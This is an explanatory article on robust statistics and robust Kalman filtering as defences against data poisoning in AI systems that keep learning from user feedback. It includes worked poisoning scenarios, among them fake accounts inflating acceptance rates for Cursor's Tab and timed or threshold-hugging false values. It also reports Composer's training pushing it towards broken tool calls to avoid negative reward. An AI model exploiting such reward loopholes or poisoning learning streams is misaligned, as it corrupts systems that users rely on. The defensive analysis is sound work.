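# Bounded-influence robust filtering as a defence against poisoned data in continually updated AI systems

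## What is a poisoned observation stream, and which AI systems learn from one?

Bounded-influence robust filtering is a family of statistical methods for tracking a quantity over time when some of the incoming data may be wrong. Each method limits how far a single observation can move the estimate. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1960s to handle stray measurements and clerical errors, and engineers later built it into the Kalman filter, the standard tool for following a moving target through noisy measurements. These methods matter for AI security because some AI systems keep learning after their release from an observation stream, which is data that arrives one item or one batch at a time and updates the model as it comes in. Anyone who can add to the stream can try to steer the model. Security researchers call the deliberate corruption of data that a model learns from "poisoning".

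Cursor, a code editor in which AI models write and revise programs, is a well-documented example. Most companies that build language models train them on a fixed dataset and release a new version every few months. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a much faster routine for Tab, the Cursor model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company releases a new version to users, records which suggestions they accept and reject, and trains on the result. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates its release to September 12, 2025.

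Cursor then extended the routine to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor produces a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, "as often as every five hours". Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor condenses billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) into reward signals, numbers that score the model's behaviour. Training then adjusts all of the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor tests each new version before release, including on its own CursorBench, and holds it back if it has become significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

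The cycle may have changed since these figures were reported. Daily Dose of Data Science, a tutorial site, dates the Composer account to March 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, as Cursor (2026) announced, and the product became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Spam filters, recommender systems and fraud detectors have also long updated themselves from what users do.

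The Tab post gives a simplified version of its reward that can illustrate poisoning in such a system. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show suggestions whose chance of acceptance exceeds 25% and to withhold the rest. If honest users accept a bad suggestion 20% of the time, its average reward is −0.05, and the model learns to withhold it. If fake accounts then supply 7% of the responses and always accept, the apparent acceptance rate rises to 25.6%, the average reward becomes positive, and the model learns to show the suggestion.

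Each of the attacker's responses in that example is an ordinary acceptance worth 0.75, the same as anyone else's. The attack depends on the attacker's share of the responses, which may only matter within a small part of the stream. Tab receives roughly 25 to 33 million requests per training round, so faking 7% of all responses would take a very large operation. But if a suggestion concerns an obscure software library and draws a thousand honest responses per round, about seventy fake acceptances are enough, assuming that the model learns about that library more or less separately from the rest. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate what a real attack would require.

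### Learning from a stream, one number at a time

Cursor trains Tab by policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely when they have earned a high reward. Its account of Composer also concerns reinforcement learning, and it describes neither system as a Kalman filter. The Kalman filter is a convenient model of learning from a stream because, in one dimension, we can calculate exactly how each observation changes the estimate.

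Suppose that the quantity to track is the level of a reservoir and that a noisy gauge reports it once an hour. The true level is the state, x. Between reports it drifts by a small random amount w, and the gauge adds a random error v:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

The first line describes a random walk. The process variance q is the variance of w and measures how fast the state drifts, while the measurement variance r is the variance of v and measures how noisy the gauge is. The filter never has access to x, so it keeps a running estimate m and a variance S for the uncertainty in that estimate. When a new observation y arrives, the filter takes four steps.

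1. It predicts. A random walk is as likely to go up as down, so the prediction is simply the old estimate m. The state may have drifted in the meantime, so the uncertainty grows to P = S + q. This is the prior variance, the uncertainty just before the observation counts.
2. It computes the residual, e = y − m, which is the gap between the observation and the prediction. Engineers call this the innovation.
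3. It computes the gain, K = P / (P + r), a fraction between 0 and 1.
4. It moves the estimate by that fraction of the residual, from m to m + Ke, and reduces the uncertainty to S = (1 − K)P.

The gain, K, depends on how uncertain the filter's estimate is relative to the gauge's readings. If the estimate is very uncertain and the gauge is good, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the new observation. If the estimate is already solid and the gauge is poor, K is close to 0 and the observation barely changes the estimate. To track several quantities at once, the filter uses the same four steps with matrices instead of single numbers.

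Set the process variance to 0.01 and the measurement variance to 1. After a while the filter settles: the uncertainty that each observation removes exactly equals the uncertainty that drift puts back. Observation removes KP and drift adds q, so in the steady state KP = q. Substituting the formula for K gives P² = q(P + r), or

P² − 0.01P − 0.01 = 0,

whose positive solution is P ≈ 0.105. The gain is then 0.105 / 1.105 ≈ 0.095. Every new observation moves the estimate by about a tenth of the residual, for as long as the filter runs.

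Past observations lose weight at a matching rate. The latest one enters the estimate with weight K, the one before it with weight K(1 − K), the one before that with K(1 − K)², and so on. The effective memory, the number of recent observations that largely determine the estimate, is roughly 1/K, or about ten. The latest ten observations carry 63% of the total weight and the latest thirty carry 95%.

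If a bad observation lies 100 units above the prediction, the filter raises its estimate by 0.095 × 100, or about 9.5 units. That is nearly a hundred times the shift from a typical observation, which is about a tenth of a unit because residuals normally have a standard deviation of about 1.05. The shift grows in proportion to the residual, without limit, so an observation 1,000 units off would move the estimate by 95. The error then fades slowly, with about 3.5 units remaining after ten clean observations, and it takes about 35 to bring the error below the filter's own standard error of 0.31.

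That standard error is misleading throughout. The formulas for P and K contain q and r but no observations, so the ordinary filter reports the same confidence after the bad observation as before it. An operator who watched only the reported uncertainty would see no sign of the bad observation.

### Why the gain cannot simply shrink

A lower gain would reduce the effect of the bad observation, and in some problems the gain falls by itself. If the state never changes, q is zero, and no new uncertainty replaces what each observation removes. A filter that starts with no prior knowledge then has a gain of 1/n at the nth observation, and its estimate is the average of all observations so far. Such a filter becomes fairly resistant to a single bad observation as it accumulates data. At the thousandth observation, the gain is 0.001, so an error of 100 units moves the estimate by only 0.1.

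However, the averaging filter is slow to follow real change. If the state jumps by one unit just after the thousandth observation, the averaging filter needs another thousand observations to cover half the distance, while the filter with a constant gain of 0.095 needs seven. Any learner that must track drift, meaning real change over time in the quantity being learned, has to keep its gain above some floor, so new observations, including false ones, can affect it for as long as it runs.

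This also means that an attacker has to control when corrupted observations arrive, as well as how many there are. Ten corrupted observations out of a thousand carry 1% of the weight in a plain average, wherever they fall. In the constant-gain filter, they may account for most of the estimate if they are among the last ten or so observations, and for almost nothing if they are not.

A coding assistant is a drifting case, because programming languages, libraries and users' habits all change. In neural-network training, the closest counterpart of the gain is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in response to each batch. Neither Cursor post gives a learning rate, so an outsider cannot work out how many hours or days of user behaviour make up Composer's effective memory.

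The comparison has other limits. Composer learns from large batches, because the reward is too noisy for small ones, so any single interaction has far less influence than it would with a gain of 0.095. Composer is also tested before each release, and the filter has no equivalent step. Finally, Composer's behaviour shapes the data it learns from next, whereas the filter's estimates do not affect the reservoir. Jackson and colleagues describe an example of this. Composer works partly by calling tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. Training then drove the model towards broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The rule for discarding bad data had created a loophole without any attack, and the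 proposed defence could do the same because it is also a rule for discounting data.

### Four kinds of attacker

The harm from corrupted observations depends on whether chance or an attacker determines their values and timing. From weakest to strongest, the cases are random faults, Huber contamination, corruption at random times with coordinated values, and corruption at times the attacker chooses.

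Nobody plans a random fault, such as a gauge sticking or a programmer hitting the accept key by mistake. The errors may be large, but there is no reason to expect them to favour one direction. If a tenth of all observations in the reservoir example are off by 100 units, up or down with equal probability, the ordinary filter's estimate fluctuates by about 7 units but stays centred on the true value.

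Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, adds an adversary with limited powers. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. The adversary picks a distribution of false values, possibly with full knowledge of the algorithm and the distribution of honest data. Each observation then comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and from the false one with probability ε, independently of all the others. The adversary can choose a distribution that always errs in the same direction. If ε is 10% and every false value is 100 units too high, the filter's estimate settles around a point 10 units above the truth and still swings by nearly 7 units.

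An attacker with coordinated values still leaves the timing of the false values to chance but can plan the values as a group. The attacker can keep each false value only slightly above the filter's current estimate, where it looks plausible, and raise the next one as the estimate rises. Canonne and colleagues define a similar model, oblivious contamination, in which the adversary fixes both the positions and the values of the false samples before the honest data exist. The values may depend on one another but not on the honest samples.

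In their setting, an attacker gains nothing by choosing positions in advance, because the samples are independent draws from a single distribution. They note that an oblivious adversary can in effect only replace honest samples at random. In a stream, order matters to a filter with a memory of ten observations, so an attacker who picks positions in advance gains real power, even without seeing any honest ones. Any ranking of attackers on a stream therefore has to treat timing as a separate power.

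The strongest attacker can choose which observations to corrupt. Suppose ten in every hundred can be corrupted. If each observation is corrupted at random with probability 10%, at least half of the filter's latest ten will be corrupt only about one time in 600, and all ten about one time in ten billion. An attacker who chooses the timing can corrupt ten in a row at any point. If each is 100 units too high, the ordinary filter ends up about 63 units off, compared with an average of 10 when the same share of observations is corrupted at random. The nearest match in Canonne and colleagues is strong, or adaptive, contamination, in which the adversary inspects all the honest samples before deciding which ones to replace and with what. A real attacker on a live stream is somewhat weaker, because nobody can inspect observations that have not yet arrived.

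Seeing the honest data helps an attacker surprisingly little when the defender's task is estimation. To locate the mean of a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions to within a distance α, a defender needs on the order of d/α² samples whether the attacker sees the data (an adaptive adversary) or not (an oblivious one). Canonne and colleagues found a difference in an easier task, deciding whether the mean is zero or at least α away from it. When d is very large, the number of samples required grows like dε²/α⁴ against an adaptive adversary and like dε³/α⁴ against an oblivious one. At ε = 1%, the oblivious case needs about a hundred times fewer samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The researchers suggest that keeping training data secret might therefore be a partial defence against poisoning. But they also give strong evidence that this advantage disappears when the defender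 must use an algorithm that runs in reasonable time, which greatly weakens the case for secrecy.

The first of these results is more relevant here because a filter produces estimates, and it suggests that secrecy gives little protection. Secrecy also doesn't stop attackers from choosing their timing. Someone with many accounts on a public coding tool can't read what other users send, but can decide when to send their own inputs.

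### Corrupted outputs and corrupted inputs

The reservoir gauge reports one number, so that is all an attacker can falsify. Most learning systems receive pairs, each made up of an input and an output that the model tries to predict from it. For Tab, the input is the code on the screen and the output is the user's decision to accept or reject a suggestion. A person who supplies data to such a system controls both, as a Tab user does by writing the code and deciding whether to accept the suggestion.

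To see why the difference matters, suppose the state is a slope b and each observation is an output y = bx + v, where x is a known input. The gain becomes K = Px / (Px² + r). With P still at 0.105 and r still at 1, an attacker who wants to shift the estimated slope by one unit with a single observation at x = 1 needs a residual of about 10.5, which is ten standard deviations from the filter's prediction. Unpoisoned data would almost never produce a residual that large, and even a crude check would catch it.

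At an input of x = 10, the necessary residual is about 11, nearly the same. But the filter's predicted spread of residuals is much larger at that input, because any error in the slope is multiplied by ten. The false observation therefore lies only 3.2 standard deviations out, and honest data produce a residual that extreme about once in 800 tries. An observation with an unusual input has a strong effect on the estimate whatever its output, which statisticians call leverage. An attacker who can falsify only outputs has to wait for such an input, but one who can also write the inputs can create it and get the full one-unit shift.

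## How does Huber's method cap the influence of one observation?

An ordinary average has the same weakness as the ordinary Kalman filter: a reading twice as far out pulls it twice as hard. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a family of estimates that keeps most of the average's precision without this weakness. His starting point was that the average solves a minimisation problem. The mean of the observations y₁, …, yₙ is the value T that makes the sum of the squared residuals (yᵢ − T)² as small as possible, and the median does the same for the absolute residuals |yᵢ − T|. Huber allowed other penalties. An M-estimate (short for "maximum-likelihood-type") is the value T that minimises

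Σ ρ(yᵢ − T),

where the loss function ρ sets the penalty for a residual of a given size.

At the minimum the slope of this sum is zero. If ψ is the derivative of ρ, then T satisfies

Σ ψ(yᵢ − T) = 0.

ψ(e) can be thought of as the pull that an observation with residual e exerts on the estimate, which settles where the upward and downward pulls balance. With the loss e²/2, the pull equals e, so it has no limit. With the absolute loss |e|, every observation pulls with strength 1, whatever the size of its residual.

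Huber's loss joins the two at a threshold k:

ρ(e) = e²/2 if |e| ≤ k

ρ(e) = k|e| − k²/2 if |e| > k

The pieces meet with the same value and the same slope. The derivative is e inside the threshold and ±k outside it, or

ψ(e) = min(k, max(−k, e)),

which is simply the residual clipped at k. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, puts the usual choice of k at around 1.5, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

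### Ten readings, some of them false

Suppose an operator takes ten readings of the reservoir so quickly that the level does not change. The true level is 50, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the readings are 48.5, 49.0, 49.3, 49.6, 49.9, 50.1, 50.4, 50.7, 51.0 and 51.5. The mean, the median and the Huber estimate with k = 1.5 all equal 50. An attacker then replaces the lowest readings with 150, one at a time.

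| Readings replaced | Mean | Huber estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 1 | 60.15 | 50.33 | 50.25 |
| 3 | 80.32 | 51.10 | 50.85 |
| 4 | 90.36 | 51.65 | 51.25 |
| 5 | 100.37 | anything from 53.0 to 148.5 | anything from 51.5 to 150 |

The Huber figures can be checked by hand. A single false reading pulls the estimate upwards with the maximum strength of 1.5. The nine genuine readings must pull it downwards by 1.5 in total, so the estimate sits 1.5/9, or 0.17, above their average of 50.17. With three false readings, the upward pull is 4.5 and only seven genuine readings are left to balance it, so the estimate sits 4.5/7, or 0.64, above their average of 50.46. With five, the upward pull is 7.5, which is also the most that five genuine readings can pull downwards. The two pulls then balance at every value in a wide range, so the data no longer determine a single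 estimate.

A computer usually finds the Huber estimate by repeated reweighting. The weight of an observation is its pull divided by its residual, ψ(e)/e, which equals 1 inside the threshold and k/|e| outside it. The steps are:

1. Start from a rough estimate, such as the median.
2. Compute each residual and its weight.
3. Take the weighted average of the observations as the new estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops moving.

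With one false reading, the median is 50.25 and the false residual is 99.75, so that reading gets a weight of 1.5/99.75, or 0.015, while the others keep a weight of 1. The weighted average is 50.33, and a second round leaves it there. The starting point hardly matters because Huber's loss is convex (its curve never bends downwards), so the sum has no false minima where the method could get stuck. Convexity also limits how well such a method can do against some attackers.

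Because of the clipping, false readings need not be extreme to have their full effect. Three readings of 52.6 would move the Huber estimate to 51.10, exactly as far as three readings of 150 do. An attacker can therefore keep false readings close to the threshold without losing influence, and there they look much like genuine readings with unusually large errors.

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, compared the same kinds of estimate on ten real measurements of how much more sleep patients got with one drug than with another. Textbooks had long copied these data as an example of a normal distribution, although the largest value, 4.6, lies far from the rest. The mean is 1.58, a variant of Huber's estimate gives 1.38 and the median is 1.30. Hampel's robust estimates all fell between 1.24 and 1.40, although they were of very different types.

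### The influence function and the breakdown point

The influence function turns the idea of a pull into a general measure of how an estimate responds to one observation. Let F be the distribution of the clean data and T(F) the estimate that an unlimited supply of such data would produce. Now mix in a tiny share ε of observations that all equal x, and write δₓ for that point mass. The influence function is the limit

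IF(x) = [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε as ε → 0.

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes the influence curve as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. For an M-estimate, the curve is the pull ψ multiplied by a constant, so a bounded ψ gives a bounded influence. On standard Gaussian data with k = 1.5, the constant is 1/0.87, because 87% of clean residuals fall inside the threshold. The influence therefore never exceeds 1.73, and one observation among n can move the estimate by at most roughly 1.73/n. For ten readings this is 0.17, which agrees with the hand calculation. The maximum influence is 1.25 for the median, and the mean has no maximum.

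The influence function is a derivative, taken as the contaminated share approaches zero, so it is reliable only for small shares. Extending it in a straight line to a share of one half would predict a shift of about 0.87, but the actual shift has no limit.

Statisticians measure resistance to larger shares of corrupted data by the breakdown point, the smallest corrupted share that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far off. The mean of ten readings has a breakdown point of one tenth, because a single reading can move it any distance if it is extreme enough. The median and the Huber estimate have a breakdown point of one half. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved the one-half result for every symmetric loss whose derivative is bounded and never decreases.

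No estimate of location can do better if adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, use a sample of six numbers to show where the limit comes from. Three are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and the other three are the same values with a large number λ added to each.

An attacker could have made this sample by adding λ to three members of a clean sample near 1.5, or by subtracting λ from three members of a clean sample near 1.5 + λ. If corrupting three observations could never move the estimate by more than some fixed amount B, the estimate for this sample would have to lie within B of the estimates for both clean samples, which are λ apart. The attacker can make this impossible by choosing λ greater than 2B, so no fixed B can hold.

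The limit disappears if the defender knows the range of the answer in advance, as Davies and Gather point out. An operator who knows that the reservoir's level is between 45 and 55 can confine the estimate to that range. The estimate will then never break down, though it may still be wrong by several units. A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a small error either. With four false readings out of ten, the Huber estimate has not broken down, but it is off by 1.65, about five times the standard error of a clean average.

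### What the clipping costs on clean data

Clipping loses some information when every reading is clean. Efficiency is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the robust estimate, on clean Gaussian data. At k = 1.5 the Huber estimate is about 96% efficient, so it needs about 4% more readings than the mean for the same precision. The median is only 64% efficient.

Errors in the data can easily cause a larger loss than that. Hampel collected reports on the quality of industrial, medical and scientific data and concluded that 5 to 10% of values are typically wrong. The statistician John Tukey had studied a mild form of contamination, in which a tenth of the observations come from a Gaussian distribution three times as wide as that of the rest. The mean's efficiency then falls to about 70%, and even the median does better.

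Huber's method trades efficiency for protection, and his 1964 theorem shows that no other estimate can guarantee a lower worst-case variance with large samples. The theorem assumes Huber contamination with probability ε and a distribution H of false values that is symmetric about the true value. For each ε, some choice of H makes the location hardest to estimate. Hampel explains that the resulting mixture is Gaussian in the middle and has exponential tails, and that the best estimate for it is Huber's, with a threshold that depends on ε. The same estimate has a smaller variance for every other permitted H, so its variance is largest in the case where no other estimate can do better.

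The optimal threshold k for a contamination fraction ε solves 2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε), where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. A threshold of 1.5 is optimal for a contamination of about 4%. At 10%, the optimal threshold drops to 1.14, which lowers the efficiency on clean data to about 92% but limits the variance to 1.49 times that of a clean average, whatever the contaminating distribution H is. The median's variance can reach 1.94 times that of a clean average, and the mean's variance has no upper limit.

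This theorem is less useful against poisoning because it assumes symmetry. If false values are as likely to be too low as too high, they add noise but no bias, so variance is the right thing to control. A poisoner pushes in one direction, and in the ten readings this moves the Huber estimate further than the median in every row that has an answer. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) removed the assumption in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* by searching for estimates that minimise a combination of variance and bias when the contamination may be lopsided.

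### Responses that fall back to zero

Under Huber's rule, a reading of 150 still pulls as hard as any other reading beyond the threshold. A redescending method reduces the pull again as the residual grows. Its crudest form is hard rejection, in which the pull equals the residual up to some cutoff c and zero beyond it. Tukey's biweight makes the descent gradual:

ψ(e) = e(1 − (e/c)²)² if |e| ≤ c, and 0 otherwise.

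A common choice is c = 4.685, which gives 95% efficiency on clean Gaussian data. The pull then peaks at 1.34, for a residual of about 2.1, and is zero for residuals beyond 4.685.

Hampel reports on simulations, begun at Princeton in 1970–71, that compared hard and smooth rejection. Hard rejection did about as well as the best smooth methods when the false values lay far from the rest. It did considerably worse when moderate outliers were just somewhat more common than in Gaussian data, because a sharp cutoff treats each one as either completely good or completely bad.

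Redescending methods defeat the crude attack on the ten readings. With three false values of 150, the biweight gives about 50.45, almost the average of the genuine readings. A more careful attacker would set the three false values to about 53.2, where they pull the estimate most, and the biweight would then move to 51.1. That is as far as the Huber estimate moves in its worst case, so the redescending method forces the attacker to choose values more carefully but does not reduce the harm a careful attack can do here.

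Because the loss is no longer convex, the equation Σψ = 0 may also have several solutions. With three false readings of 150, one solution is 50.45 and another is 150, where the false readings fit perfectly and the genuine ones are too far away to have any influence. A program that starts from the median finds the correct solution, 50.45. If it starts from the mean, 80.32, every reading lies beyond the cutoff, so all the weights are zero and the calculation stalls.

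The remedy is to find the solution with the smallest total loss, or at least to start from a robust estimate. Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, starts with a fit that has a high breakdown point, uses its residuals to estimate the noise level, and only then applies a redescending response. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, show how much the choice of solution can matter in regression. For one redescending loss, the solution with the smallest total loss remains bounded even when nearly half the outputs are corrupted, but in some examples changing a single output can move another solution arbitrarily far. Finding a robust starting point is harder for a filter, because it naturally starts from its own previous estimate, which an attacker may already have moved.

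### Why clipping residuals does not limit leverage

In regression, such as the earlier problem of fitting a slope b to pairs of inputs and outputs, Huber's equation becomes

Σ ψ(yᵢ − xᵢb) xᵢ = 0.

The clipping limits the first factor to ±k, but the input multiplies it, and nothing limits the input.

Suppose that the true slope is 5 and that nine honest observations all have x = 1 and outputs that average 5. An attacker adds one observation with x = 100 and y = 0. At k = 1.5, the honest observations can exert a combined pull of at most 13.5, while the false one can exert a pull of up to 150. The pulls balance when the false observation's residual is only 0.135, so the fitted line passes almost exactly through it and the slope falls to 0.001. The false observation then has the smallest residual of the ten, so a search for large residuals would not find it.

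If inputs can be corrupted, Huber regression therefore has the same breakdown point as least squares, one observation out of n. Mizera and Müller point out that this holds for every M-estimate whose response never decreases. They also show that the breakdown point changes when the inputs are fixed, as in a planned experiment, and only the outputs can be false. In *Robustness of ℓ1-Norm Estimation*, Flores studies regression with the absolute loss under the same restriction and notes that the results extend to Huber's loss. With inputs spread evenly in all directions, the method very probably tolerates about 30% false outputs when the number of coefficients is moderate, and the share approaches 50% as that number grows. Whether an attacker can corrupt the inputs thus matters more to Huber's method than how extreme the outputs are.

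Two classical remedies use a weight w(x) that shrinks as the input becomes more unusual. Colin Mallows proposed multiplying the pull by the weight:

Σ w(xᵢ) ψ(rᵢ) xᵢ = 0,

where rᵢ is the residual in units of the noise. Fred Schweppe's version puts the weight inside the response as well:

Σ w(xᵢ) ψ(rᵢ / w(xᵢ)) xᵢ = 0.

With Huber's ψ, Schweppe's rule clips the residual at k·w(x) instead of k. In practice, the two rules differ in how they treat honest observations with unusual inputs, which are often the most informative. Mallows's rule discounts all of them, while Schweppe's leaves those with small residuals at full strength and clips larger residuals at the lower threshold. If w(x) is 1/|x| when |x| > 1, the false observation in the example has a pull of at most 1.5 under either rule. The estimated slope is then about 4.83, close to the true value of 5.

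Both remedies bound the influence of each observation, but they become less resistant to groups of bad observations as the model gains coefficients. According to Rousseeuw, the breakdown point of these generalised M-estimates is at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coefficients. He credits this limit to Maronna, Bustos and Yohai (1979) and to Donoho and Huber (1983). The limit is a third of the data for a line with a slope and an intercept, and about 1% for a model with a hundred coefficients.

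Flores instead summarises the 1979 work as showing that the best possible breakdown point falls like 1/√(2p) when p is large and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. For fifty coefficients, Rousseeuw's formula gives 2% and Flores's gives 10%, so they cannot both be the ceiling for the same estimators under the same conditions. In both formulas, the ceiling falls towards zero as coefficients are added. Martin, Yohai and Zamar (1989), in *Min-Max Bias Robust Regression*, found the same decline in the generalised M-estimate that has the smallest worst-case bias.

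These figures may be optimistic in practice, because the noise level is usually unknown too. *The breakdown point of simultaneous general M estimates of regression and scale* (Maronna and Yohai, 1991) found that estimating the noise level together with the coefficients generally gives a much lower breakdown point than estimating either alone.

### How outliers hide one another

Deleting readings more than three standard deviations from the mean before taking an ordinary average is a popular rule, but it fails on the ten readings even when only one is false. A false reading of 150 raises the mean to 60.15 and the standard deviation to 31.6, so it lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. No reading in a sample of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

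With three false readings, the standard deviation rises to 48 and each false reading lies only 1.4 standard deviations from the centre. Adding more false readings has made each one look more normal, an effect statisticians call masking. Similar outliers distort the centre and spread that the rule uses to judge them, so each makes the others harder to detect.

Robust measures of centre and spread avoid the problem in this example. The median of the ten readings is 50.85, and the median distance from it is 0.85. Multiplying that distance by 1.483, the standard correction for Gaussian data, gives a spread of 1.26. Each reading of 150 is then about 79 spreads from the median.

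In regression, masking can defeat the bounded-influence methods too. Rousseeuw generated 30 good points along a line with slope 1 and intercept 2, then added a cluster of 20 bad points to the right of them and below the line. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber's method and the Mallows and Schweppe versions gave almost exactly the same line. The largest least-squares residuals belonged to good points, so deleting the worst-fitting points would have removed good ones. Rousseeuw chose the share of bad points, 40% of the sample, to exceed the 33% limit for two coefficients, so the test is weak evidence about smaller shares.

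Rousseeuw's method, least median of squares, recovered a slope of 0.97. It fits the line that minimizes the median squared residual, which here means finding the narrowest strip that covers half the points. Its breakdown point is close to one half however many coefficients there are.

In a second test, Rousseeuw created four outliers by replacing a few values in a real dataset on the density of wood, with 20 observations and six coefficients. Only one least-squares residual stood out, and it did not belong to an outlier. The generalised M-estimates that he could compute were almost the same as the least-squares estimates, but the residuals from least median of squares exposed all four outliers. Least median of squares is inefficient on clean data and slow to compute, so Rousseeuw recommended it mainly for finding suspicious observations, which an analyst could then set aside before running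 least squares again.

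## How is that cap built into a Kalman filter?

A batch method such as the Huber estimate can revisit every observation repeatedly. A Kalman filter uses each observation once, when it arrives, and then keeps only its estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate. A robust filter therefore has to limit an observation's effect as it arrives, and can compare it only with the filter's own prediction.

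### Where an observation enters the filter

Most filters track several quantities together, such as a vehicle's position and velocity. The state x is then a list of numbers, and the variances become covariance matrices, which also record how the errors in different quantities go together. A matrix F describes how the state moves from one step to the next, and a matrix H describes which parts of the state the sensor reports. Q and R are the matrix versions of the process variance q and the measurement variance r. The filter first predicts the new state and its uncertainty:

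m⁻ = F m

P = F S Fᵀ + Q

It then updates both with the new observation:

e = y − H m⁻

K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

m = m⁻ + K e

S = (I − K H) P

Here ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If F and H both equal 1, these are the four steps of the reservoir filter.

The observation y affects the estimate only through the correction Ke, which is proportional to the residual e, as in the reservoir filter. Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work*, traces the filter's lack of robustness to this linearity. When only observations may be false, only the correction needs a bound, because the prediction step uses no new observation.

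### Early robust versions

Masreliez and Martin (1977), in *Robust bayesian estimation for the linear model and robustifying the Kalman filter*, changed the assumed distribution of the noise. They treated two situations separately: heavy-tailed observation errors with a Gaussian state, and a heavy-tailed state with Gaussian observation errors. (A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian one.)

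In the first situation, with one dimension, the correction is P·g(e), where g(e) is how steeply the log of the predicted density falls as the residual e grows. For Gaussian noise, g(e) = e/(P + r), which gives the ordinary filter. For heavy-tailed noise, g levels off or returns towards zero, which limits the correction. According to Ruckdeschel, their filter is redescending, so the most harmful false observations are those near the peak of its response, as with Tukey's biweight. These are much harder to spot than extreme ones, particularly when observations have many dimensions.

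Other researchers treated the update as a small regression. In one dimension, the ordinary update finds the x that minimises

(x − m⁻)²/2P + (y − x)²/2r,

a compromise between the prediction and the observation. Replacing the second term with Huber's loss limits the observation's pull. In the reservoir filter with k = 1.5, a distant observation pulls with a strength of 1.5 and the prediction pulls back with strength (x − m⁻)/P, so the estimate can move by at most 0.105 × 1.5, or about 0.158.

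*A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (Liu, 2026) places Boncelet and Dickinson's 1983 filter and Gandhi and Mili's 2010 filter in the regression family. Gandhi and Mili used a generalised M-estimator, which also discounts observations with unusual inputs. The regression approach requires an iterative calculation for every observation.

Ruckdeschel avoids the iteration by clipping the correction itself:

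Ke · min(1, b/|Ke|)

The correction keeps its direction, but its length never exceeds b. In the reservoir filter, setting b = 0.143 is equivalent to clipping the residual at 1.5.

An operator can choose b by deciding how much extra mean squared error to accept on clean data, which Ruckdeschel likens to an insurance premium. In the reservoir filter, b = 0.143 raises that error by about 0.6% in a single step. The operator can also choose b from the expected share of false observations. In one dimension, Ruckdeschel's condition for the best b is the same as the equation for Huber's optimal threshold if the correction is measured in units of its own standard deviation, which is 0.1 in the reservoir filter. A cap of 0.143 is then optimal for about 4.6% false observations, and a cap of 0.114 for 10%.

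"Optimal" here means that no other rule has a smaller worst-case mean squared error when each observation has a fixed probability of being replaced by an arbitrary value. In this theorem, the most damaging false values follow the tails of the distribution of genuine observations beyond the clipping point, so they look like genuine ones with large errors.

The guarantee is exact only for a filter's first step, because the errors are no longer precisely Gaussian after a clipped correction. It also assumes that the false values are independent of the state, which would not hold if the attacker could see the state.

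In a simulated run with three false observations, the clipped filter had a mean squared error of 0.91, against 15.25 for the ordinary filter. On clean data, its error was somewhat higher, at 0.75 against 0.59. When the state itself shifted suddenly, its error was much higher, at 6.54 against 1.04, because it could follow the change only in capped steps.

### The weighted observation likelihood filter

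The weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF) bounds the correction by changing the noise variance for each observation. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*. They wanted to avoid both the simulations that Masreliez and Martin's approach relied on and the repeated optimisation in many later filters.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior distribution of the state by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation given each possible state. Generalised Bayesian methods replace the negative logarithm of the likelihood with another loss. WoLF multiplies that negative logarithm by W², where W is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the observation and the filter's prediction of it. With Gaussian noise, this has the same effect as dividing the noise variance by W², so the filter treats an observation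 with a weight of 0.1 as if its noise variance were a hundred times larger.

The full algorithm has six steps.

1. Predict the state m⁻ and its uncertainty P, as in the ordinary filter.
2. Compute the predicted observation, ŷ = H m⁻, and the residual, e = y − ŷ.
3. Compute the weight, w = W(y, ŷ).
4. Update the uncertainty: S⁻¹ = P⁻¹ + w² Hᵀ R⁻¹ H.
5. Compute the gain: K = w² S Hᵀ R⁻¹.
6. Update the estimate: m = m⁻ + K e.

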